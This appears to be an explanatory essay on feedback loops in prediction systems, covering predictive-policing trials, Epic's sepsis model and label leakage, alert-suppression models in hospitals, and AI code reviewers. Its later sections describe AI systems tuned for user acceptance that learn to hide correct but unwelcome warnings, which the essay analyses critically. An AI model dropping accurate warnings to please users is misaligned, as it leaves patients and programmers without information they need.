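The two estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that the software's map prevented more crime than the analyst's. The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, so they could have patrolled the boxes less on high-crime days simply because they were busy. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers.

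Philadelphia tested HunchLab in 2015 and early 2016. The city's police assigned 20 districts at random to three ways of using its forecasts or to ordinary policing, first for property crime and then, after a new draw, for violent crime. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, gives these results compared with ordinary policing:

| What officers did | Property crime | Violent crime |
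|---|---|---|
| Heard about the boxes at the start of a shift | No significant difference | 56% higher |
| Patrolled the boxes in a marked car | 46% lower | 24% higher |
| Patrolled the boxes in an unmarked car | No significant difference | No significant difference |

CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective", although an older page on the site rated it "No Effects". Neither label reflects the large fall in property crime with marked cars. The rise in violence is hard to explain, since telling officers about a few boxes seems unlikely to cause it. Each group had only five districts, so one or two unusual ones could have strongly affected the results. The trial also did not send marked cars to places officers had picked themselves, so the fall in property crime may have come from the cars rather than the forecasts.

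### Whether officers followed the map

A feedback loop can occur only if the forecasts change where officers go. The Markup looked for evidence that they did in 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021, which the company had left unprotected online. In 32 of the 38, the areas with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the city or county as a whole.

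These areas also had more arrests per person in all 11 places that supplied arrest data. But arrests there were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. This suggests PredPol mostly flagged areas where police were already active, and there is little sign that individual predictions led to arrests.

Many officers may have ignored the software. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2% of its predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, an official review found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. Nearly every other department refused to release such records, and The Markup could not test how often the predicted crimes took place.

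PredPol's founders studied arrests in Los Angeles and reported that people of colour made up a similar share of those arrested on days when officers used the software's map and days when they used an analyst's. Semsar and colleagues note that this study did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use of the software. The study is evidence that the software was no worse than analysts over a few months, but the runaway feedback in the urn model could take years to appear.

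The evidence for runaway loops comes from mathematics and simulations, and field studies neither confirm nor rule them out. The risk is greatest where police forecast offences that they mostly discover themselves and officers follow the map. In Los Angeles, the pressure for forecasts that patrols could use may even have reduced the risk, because it favoured forecasting burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

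### Rules for people and for places

Use of the early products has declined. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and several other departments told The Markup that they had dropped it. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, but other US police departments can still buy software that forecasts where crime will occur.

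Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or their personality traits. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen. The British government is moving towards more forecasting, and in August 2025 it announced plans for an AI-based crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

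## Hospital warnings that learn from treatment already under way

Hospital software can learn what doctors already suspect instead of what they have missed, much as police software can learn where officers went instead of where crime happened. The best evidence comes from research on sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals.

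Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are vague, and many patients with a fever and a fast pulse turn out to have something else, so a system that spotted sepsis before doctors did could save lives.

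The best-known attempt is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells the software many US hospitals use to keep patient records, released the first version in 2018. The model combines data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggests one between 5 and 8.

### What an order for a blood culture reveals

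A patient's record contains measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and a list of what staff have done for her. A doctor might order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, because a patient looks grey and seems muddled. Even if nobody records these signs, the computer stores the order and its time. In past records, patients with such an order had sepsis more often than others, so a model that receives orders as input learns to raise the score when one appears. The resulting alert goes to the doctor who ordered the test and already suspected an infection.

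Suppose 1,000 patients have identical vital signs and 100 of them have sepsis. Doctors examine them all and order cultures for 200, including 80 of those with sepsis:

| | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any orders | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Culture ordered | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| No culture ordered | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

If the alert threshold is 20%, the system flags exactly the 200 patients doctors already suspect have sepsis. The 20 sepsis patients the doctors overlooked need the warning most, but their estimated risk falls from 10% to 2.5%.

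This is label leakage, like the radiologists' pen marks on the chest X-rays, and it also makes a model fragile. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis. If a hospital began testing lactate more routinely, an order would be weaker evidence that the doctor suspected sepsis, and a model that relied on lactate orders would become less accurate.

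The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and its labels also depended on doctors' actions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. They therefore trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

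### Testing the model before treatment begins

Researchers usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such a model separates patients with sepsis from those without. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. In the example above, the AUROC is 0.5 before the doctors order anything and 0.83 afterwards, although the model adds nothing to what the doctors know.

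Researchers at the University of Michigan first tested the Epic model in 2021, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and sent alerts on 18% of patients, according to NHLBI, the US heart and lung research institute. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested whether the model could find sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They looked for four signs that doctors had begun to respond: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

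For each stay, the researchers took the highest score the model produced before a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the fairest test of an early warning, and on that test the model did no better than chance. About 5% of all patients had sepsis, so a nurse who visited patients at random would have found as many cases per visit.

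The AUROC depended on which order set the cutoff. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the blood culture order, it was 0.53. When they used scores from before the fluids order, it was 0.61, almost the same as when they used scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. Doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect infection, which may explain the difference. But fewer than a third of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came after they had met the criteria, so the fluids cutoff removed little data.

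Another explanation for the model's poor early performance is that it had less to work with. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders:

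| | Before sepsis criteria | Before any sign of treatment | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Since the comparison model could not use doctors' orders, its drop gives a rough idea of how much harder prediction is early in a stay. By that measure, scarce data explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and that model's reliance on orders may explain much of the rest. The split is approximate because missing data may affect the two models differently. The comparison model was close to chance before treatment began, so simply removing orders from the inputs would not have produced a useful early warning.

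### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing company documents, reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended training the algorithm on each hospital's own data before use.

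The new version does much better on the test the first one failed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its correct sepsis alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system.

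These figures leave out some of the fastest cases. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues also found little or no loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions, but another measure of accuracy improved at the same cutoff, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed.

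The usual way of testing these models can also make them look more useful than they are. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a copy of the second version that Epic had not adapted to their hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the hour-by-hour test, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

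The second version's labels still depend on doctors. A patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as healthy. This is the same selective-labels problem as in policing, and testing the model only on scores from before treatment does not solve it.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

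### Whether patients benefit

Accuracy tests cannot show whether an alert helps patients. Even a mediocre alert may help by reminding a busy doctor to prescribe antibiotics. To measure the benefit, researchers must compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the two groups similar.

Epic has such a trial on its side. In September 2021, a few months after the first Michigan study, Epic (2021) publicised a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. It covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Doctors saw the model's alerts for 285 of them, and the system silenced the alerts for the other 313. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports the median results:

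| | Alerts shown | Alerts silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said the Michigan researchers had asked how well the model performs, while his team asked whether doctors do better with it. Both results can be right, because a doctor who has ordered a lactate test may wait for the result before prescribing antibiotics. An alert at that point can save time even though it comes too late to count as an early warning.

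MetroHealth's system also notified a pharmacist automatically. A pharmacist may not know what the doctor suspects, so she can learn something new even from an alert based on the doctor's own orders. The trial cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of involving the pharmacist.

The evidence for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, covers more patients but is weaker. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

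But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they may have been quicker to confirm those for patients with straightforward infections, who were more likely to survive anyway. The difference could also reflect better staffing on some wards. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rates the study at serious risk of this kind of bias.

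A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared one health system before and after clinicians could see the Epic model's scores. The researchers used the earlier records to estimate what would have happened without the model. In the four months after its introduction, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

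The fall in deaths seems too large for the alert alone to explain. It amounts to a third of all expected deaths, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent almost every death involving sepsis. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in care or in the mix of patients could have caused much of the fall.

Comparing death rates among sepsis patients before and after an alert is introduced can also mislead, because the alert may prompt doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases of sepsis and 20 of those patients die. After it introduces an alert, doctors diagnose 50 additional mild cases, none of them fatal. The death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the alert saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study that linked the Epic model to 44% lower odds of dying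 from sepsis.

Randomised trials support the claim that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. The evidence that alerts reduce deaths is weaker. Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI tools in use at hospitals and clinics for various conditions. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

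Hospitals that want an alert on every ward can still test it fairly by introducing it to the wards in random order. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a plan to do this with a simpler, rule-based alert in 45 wards, switching it on in five at a time.

### Whether pressure to act caused the leak

The first Epic model was meant to flag patients before they developed sepsis, but at Michigan much of its apparent accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors had begun to respond. These cases were also easy to act on, because a doctor had already examined the patient and the next steps were familiar.

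One possible source of pressure is SEP-1, a federal quality measure of whether hospitals give sepsis patients a set of tests and treatments on time. Kamran and colleagues note that it encourages early treatment, so doctors may order tests before a patient meets the formal criteria. The measure also gives hospitals a reason to want alerts that help staff complete the required steps, even if a doctor already suspects sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* found that AI systems most consistently improved measures such as compliance and time to antibiotics, but improving these does not necessarily improve patient outcomes.

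But SEP-1 is unlikely to explain why the first Epic model learned from doctors' actions. Epic built the model on records from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and SEP-1 took effect only in October 2015. The measure may have helped sell the model and may have raised the share of Michigan patients whose treatment began before they met the criteria.

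A simpler explanation is that the orders were in the data, and training gives weight to any input that helps to predict the label. There is no sign that Epic included antibiotics to make alerts easier to act on. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, suspects that some of the model's data captured doctors' suspicions "perhaps unintentionally", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The billing codes and treatment times used for the labels were probably convenient to obtain, but that is different from the cases being easy to treat.

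The evidence of pressure to act is much more direct for TREWS. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used it. Clinicians there wanted to check alerts against what they saw at the bedside. In response to their feedback, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone.

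That change made alerts easier to confirm but shortened the warning time. It may still have been the right choice, because an early alert doesn't help the patient if the doctor dismisses it, and Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped staff trust the system. But they did not compare the system with a version that alerted earlier, so nobody knows whether the gain in trust was worth the lost time.

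### Why a redundant alert can look successful

A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis will probably agree with a sepsis alert. The hospital's records will then show that a doctor confirmed the alert and that treatment followed within minutes, even though she had decided to treat before the alert appeared.

Suppose a hospital tries two systems, each of which sends 100 alerts:

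| | Alerts mostly after doctors suspect sepsis | Alerts mostly before doctors suspect sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that doctors confirm | 70 | 25 |
| Patients treated sooner because of the alert | 3 | 20 |

If the hospital judged the systems by how often doctors agreed, it would choose the one that helped far fewer patients.

The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed disliked an older rule-based system partly because it kept alerting them after the diagnosis was clear. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

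A better measure of an alert's value is how many patients it flags whom doctors would otherwise have treated late. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first Epic model correctly flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. In 660 of those, the patient received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours of it. An alert had the best chance of helping in the other 183. Since the model flagged about 6,900 stays, staff would have had to check roughly 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

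## Alerts tuned to be accepted

If only one alert in 38 gives a doctor a real chance to help, she may start dismissing them all. People respond less to alerts when they get too many, which researchers call alert fatigue. One remedy is to train a model to predict which alerts a doctor would ignore, and then hide those alerts. This is the most direct form of pressure for flags that people will act on, because it selects alerts by whether doctors are likely to accept them.

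### Why doctors ignore alerts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns software that warns doctors about problems with a prescription, such as a drug interaction or an allergy. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

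Experts judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts, but for drug interactions the share of appropriate overrides ranged from none to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the US primary care providers who overrode such alerts most often. About 68% were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. An override is therefore weak evidence that the alert was worthless.

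*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded with too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may grow used to any alert they see often. The study covered 112 clinicians in New York who had received about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when a larger share were repeats about the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not fade over time, which favours the overload explanation.

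If overload is the cause, hiding some alerts could make doctors pay more attention to the rest. The simplest way is to limit the number. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* suggests showing an alert about helping a patient quit smoking at most two or three times per visit. It advises against switching off pop-ups altogether, because staff responded to them much more than to alerts that did not interrupt their work. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes another option, which is to put high-risk patients on a ranked list for a team such as the hospital's pharmacists.

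Hospitals can also write better alert rules. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of a cholesterol-screening alert for a hospice patient. Excluding hospice patients removes alerts that would help nobody, and doctors can read and check the rule. A model trained on doctors' responses may find the same pattern, but it will also learn to hide alerts that doctors should have followed but didn't.

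### A model that hides vaccine reminders

The best-documented example is SmartCDS, which Chen, Chokshi and colleagues built at NYU Langone Health in New York and described in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020). The number of different pop-up alerts there had grown from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. The team started with a reminder to offer patients the shingles vaccine. In December 2018, clinicians ordered the vaccine after only 6.4% of these reminders.

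The label for each visit was 1 if the clinician responded to the reminder or ordered the vaccine, and 0 otherwise. Postponing the reminder or recording that the patient had refused also counted as a response, so the label measured attention to the reminder more than acceptance of it. The inputs included the clinician's specialty, the patient's details, and the clinician's past response rate to the reminder. Past response rates ranged from 0% to 92% and had the most influence on which reminders the model hid.

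Every day, the system added the previous day's data, retrained the model and scored the next day's appointments. It hid the reminder for any appointment that scored below a threshold, which the team set to hide about half of all reminders. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored 99.8% of the reminders in the lower half of the ranking.

Chen and colleagues then ran a six-week pilot in early 2019, switching the model on and off in alternate weeks. It hid 43.67% of the potential reminders, with these results:

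| Weekly average | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Reminders with a response | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

Clinicians saw 42% fewer reminders and ordered almost as many vaccines. The drop of five orders a week could easily be due to chance. But with only three weeks of data under each condition, the margin of error is about 40 orders either way, so the true drop could be more than 10%.

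Six weeks is also too short to show what daily retraining does over several years. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians might get used to seeing fewer reminders and respond to fewer of those that remain. The overall response rate did fall gradually during the pilot, though seasonal changes could have affected it too.

### Responses that nobody sees

The harder problem is that nobody can observe how a clinician would have responded to a hidden reminder. Suppose a doctor ignores vaccine reminders during a busy winter, and the model starts hiding them. By summer she has time to discuss vaccines, but she sees few reminders. If the developers label the hidden reminders as ignored in the training data, those reminders look like further evidence that she isn't interested. If the developers leave them out, the model still relies on the winter's data.

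The pilot partly protected against this. The model did not hide reminders at a patient's first visit and did not cover walk-in visits, so a doctor still had some chances to show that her habits had changed. Without such exceptions, a system could keep hiding reminders from her indefinitely.

A hospital can learn what hiding alerts does to patients by hiding them at random. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, a study of patients with sudden kidney damage, the system logged the control group's alerts without showing them to anyone. The MetroHealth sepsis trial used a similar method. A hospital with a system like SmartCDS could show a random sample of the alerts the model would otherwise hide, then compare vaccination rates.

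Whether SmartCDS drifted depends on its goal. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove "low-value" alerts, but their labels recorded whether a clinician responded, not whether the patient would benefit. Every reminder was for a patient who met the hospital's criteria. The pilot looks promising if the goal was to save clinicians' time without losing many vaccinations. If the goal was to vaccinate everyone eligible, the system worked against it by suppressing reminders for patients whose doctors habitually ignored them, even though those patients needed the vaccine as much as others did.

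### Predicting each doctor's answer

Some clinicians want alerts that fit their own preferences. One doctor interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted to see only the alerts they had decided were useful.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) designed a model that could do something similar for prescriptions. They used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital, and trained the model to predict whether the doctor would accept each alert. The inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the identity of the doctor. The best version had an AUROC of 0.94.

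They propose that the hospital hide an alert when the model predicts the doctor will reject it, or show it in a form that doesn't interrupt them. A weekly email would list all the alerts, including the hidden ones, so doctors could still notice a mistake, but possibly days after the patient started taking the drug.

The model correctly identified 87% of the alerts that doctors accepted, so a hospital that followed its predictions would hide the other 13%. It treats a doctor's wrong rejection the same as a correct one. Poly and colleagues did not use the model on live prescriptions or test whether the alerts it would hide mattered to patients.

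In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) reviewed research published up to March 2024 and found that most studies of AI in clinical decision support systems took place at a single site. They call for randomised trials across several hospitals to measure how often drugs harm patients.

### When ranking by acceptance works better

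Ranking by acceptance can still be the right choice. Suppose a hospital can send 100 flags a week and has two kinds of patient. In easy cases, 10% of patients will have the event the hospital wants to prevent, and staff accept 60% of flags. In hard cases, 30% will have the event, but staff accept only 15% of flags because they are unsure what to do. Ranking by risk selects the hard cases, while ranking by acceptance selects the easy ones. If staff are equally likely to accept a flag whether or not the patient will have the event, they would accept flags for an average of 6 patients a week who will have it when ranking by acceptance, compared with 4.5 when ranking by risk.

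If staff are equally likely to accept a flag whether or not the patient will have the event, the results are:

| | 100 easy cases | 100 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will have the event | 10 | 30 |
| Flags accepted | 60 | 15 |
| Events acted on | 6 | 4.5 |

Ranking by acceptance leads staff to act on more events, even though it picks lower-risk patients. This holds until staff accept more than 20% of the flags for hard cases, because 20% of 30 events is 6.

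Ranking by risk reaches more events if staff can tell which hard cases are real. Suppose they still accept 15 flags, but 8 are for patients who will have the event. Ranking by risk then reaches 8 events, compared with 6 from flagging easy cases. Even if staff can't tell, ranking by risk can be better because it requires fewer actions. Staff act on 15 hard cases to reach 4.5 events and on 60 easy cases to reach 6. The extra 1.5 events take 45 more actions, so flagging easy cases is worthwhile only if preventing one event justifies at least 30 actions.

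Ranking alerts by likely acceptance can keep staff from improving at hard cases, even when it is the better ranking today. If training raised acceptance of hard cases from 15% to 30%, staff would act on 9 events instead of 6. But a hospital that flags only easy cases gives staff no practice with hard ones. It also stops collecting the data that would show their skill improving, so it continues to justify the ranking with the old figure of 15%.

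### When doctors reject good advice

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the term "suppression bias" for the failure in which a system learns to stop making correct recommendations because many users find them hard to carry out.

The main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose a system recommends one to 50 primary care doctors, and 35 reject the advice because they aren't confident about starting patients on the drug. They refer their patients to a heart specialist instead, which delays treatment. If the system treats every rejection as evidence that the drug is a poor choice, it will stop recommending it. It would be better to help the 35 doctors prescribe the drug safely.

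Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override:

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the doctor knows something the system doesn't | The patient says she has not been taking her medicine | The data the system has about patients |
| Judgement: the doctor has the same information and disagrees | A high potassium level makes the drug a poor choice | The recommendation |
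| Workflow: the doctor agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing, because the override says little about the advice |
| Protocol: a local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a heart specialist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability: the doctor lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | The support that staff receive |

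An acceptance rate combines all five. It can also be misleadingly high, because some clinicians accept nearly everything without thinking about it.

Singh and colleagues' remedy adapts a method that companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences. It gives more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. If κ is a clinician's estimated skill, from 0 to 1, the weight is

β₀ + β₁κ,

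where β₀ is the weight everyone gets and β₁ is the extra weight for skill. Suppose the 35 unsure doctors have a skill of 0.2, and the 15 who accept the advice have a skill of 0.9. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the 15 skilled doctors have a combined weight of 15 and the others 10.5, so the system keeps the recommendation. If β₀ is 0.5, the unsure doctors win by 24.5 to 21. The correction therefore works only if the developers make the basic weight small enough.

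It also depends on knowing who is skilled. The system judges this partly by how well its current estimate of the right treatment predicts each clinician's choices. If it has already learned the wrong treatment from the majority, it will rate the 15 skilled doctors as incompetent. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular, and propose starting from medical guidelines and clinicians' credentials, then checking the results against patient outcomes. Giving skilled clinicians extra weight would also amplify any bad habit they share.

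Once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so if dropping it was a mistake, the override data won't show it. Overrides may fall, which makes the system look better. Singh and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor which recommendations have disappeared, compare them with guidelines, and occasionally show some that the system ranks low.

The evidence for suppression bias is still thin. The 35 doctors are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company that has a product of this kind. They say that good recommendations gradually disappeared in the company's early work with clinicians, but they give no figures, and they are still testing the remedy. The system also has to infer the type of most overrides, because clinicians rarely record it.

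Less experienced staff may not reject more advice than experienced staff do. Singh and colleagues assume in their examples that nurse practitioners early in their careers reject difficult recommendations more often than experienced doctors do. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The assumption could still hold for difficult recommendations, since following a simple warning may take less confidence than starting a new treatment.

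### Google's rule for unwanted warnings

Software companies face the same problem with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and warn programmers about possible bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google made its programmers more willing to use these tools. In 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an earlier tool and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

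Google adopted the idea of an "effective false positive", a warning that does not lead the programmer to take positive action. This includes a warning about a real bug if the programmer doesn't understand it and does nothing, but not a mistaken warning that prompts the programmer to tidy up the code.

When Google's programmers review proposed changes to code, they can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each automatic warning. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks on a tool's warnings goes above 10%, the team in charge disables the tool until its developers improve it. Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to keep programmers satisfied.

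Google's criteria also favour bugs that are convenient to fix, since warnings during review should be "actionable and easy to fix". Warnings that stop a program from being built must meet stricter rules. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that these rules exclude some serious problems, because a tool cannot always detect or fix them automatically.

When programmers rejected a warning, Google sent each complaint to a person who could find out why. For example, one check warned programmers when they passed the wrong number of values to a function that prints text. About once a week, someone marked the warning "Not useful" and said it was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the programmers had misunderstood what the function could do. The check's developers rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. A model trained to hide unpopular warnings could have removed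 this one instead.

### AI code reviewers

Developers of AI code reviewers often prefer to miss some bugs rather than post too many unwanted comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers say they accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning a somewhat smaller share of bugs found, in exchange for comments that programmers trust. They argue that people will stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, which will then catch no bugs.

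They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where C_saved is the cost that catching the bug avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and the bug would cost 10 hours to repair later. If each comment has a 5% chance of being right, 20 comments will save 600 minutes on average and waste 290. The comments are worth showing, even though 19 out of 20 are wrong.

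A system tuned for acceptance would hide alerts that people are unlikely to act on. Many developers of AI code reviewers judge them by how often programmers act on their comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of comments. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

Cursor, which makes programming software, has used acceptance most openly. Its AI code reviewer, Bugbot, came out of testing in July 2025. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that programmers at that time fixed 52% of the bugs Bugbot flagged before merging the change, and counts the rest as false positives. By April 2026 the share fixed was nearly 80%. Cursor also compared six AI reviewers on public code, using an AI system to judge whether programmers had dealt with each comment,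 and found rates from 31% for Google's Gemini Code Assist to 78% for Bugbot. The comparison doesn't show how many bugs each reviewer missed.

A system's acceptance rate can rise without the system finding fewer problems. In *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*, Kaplan reports that the share of Bugbot's reported issues that programmers fixed rose from 52% to 76%, while the number of issues it reported per review nearly doubled. Programmers were therefore fixing almost three times as many reported issues per review, which suggests that Bugbot had improved.

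Bugbot now also learns from programmers' reactions and replies, and from human reviewers' comments. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* explains that the system turns these into rules for later reviews and disables rules that stop being useful. Like SmartCDS, it could learn not to flag problems that a team habitually ignores, though human reviewers' comments may point it to problems it had missed.

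Other companies have also tried to reduce unwanted comments:

- **CodeRabbit:** Users found its reviews "too pedantic" after it adopted OpenAI's GPT-5. CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that a newer model and better filtering cut the number of comments by about a third and made each one about 35% more likely to be right. On these figures, the number of correct comments fell by about 10%, although the company says the reviewer found essentially the same kinds of bugs in its test of 25 difficult changes.
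- **GitHub:** Its Copilot reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, which argues that "Silence is better than noise."
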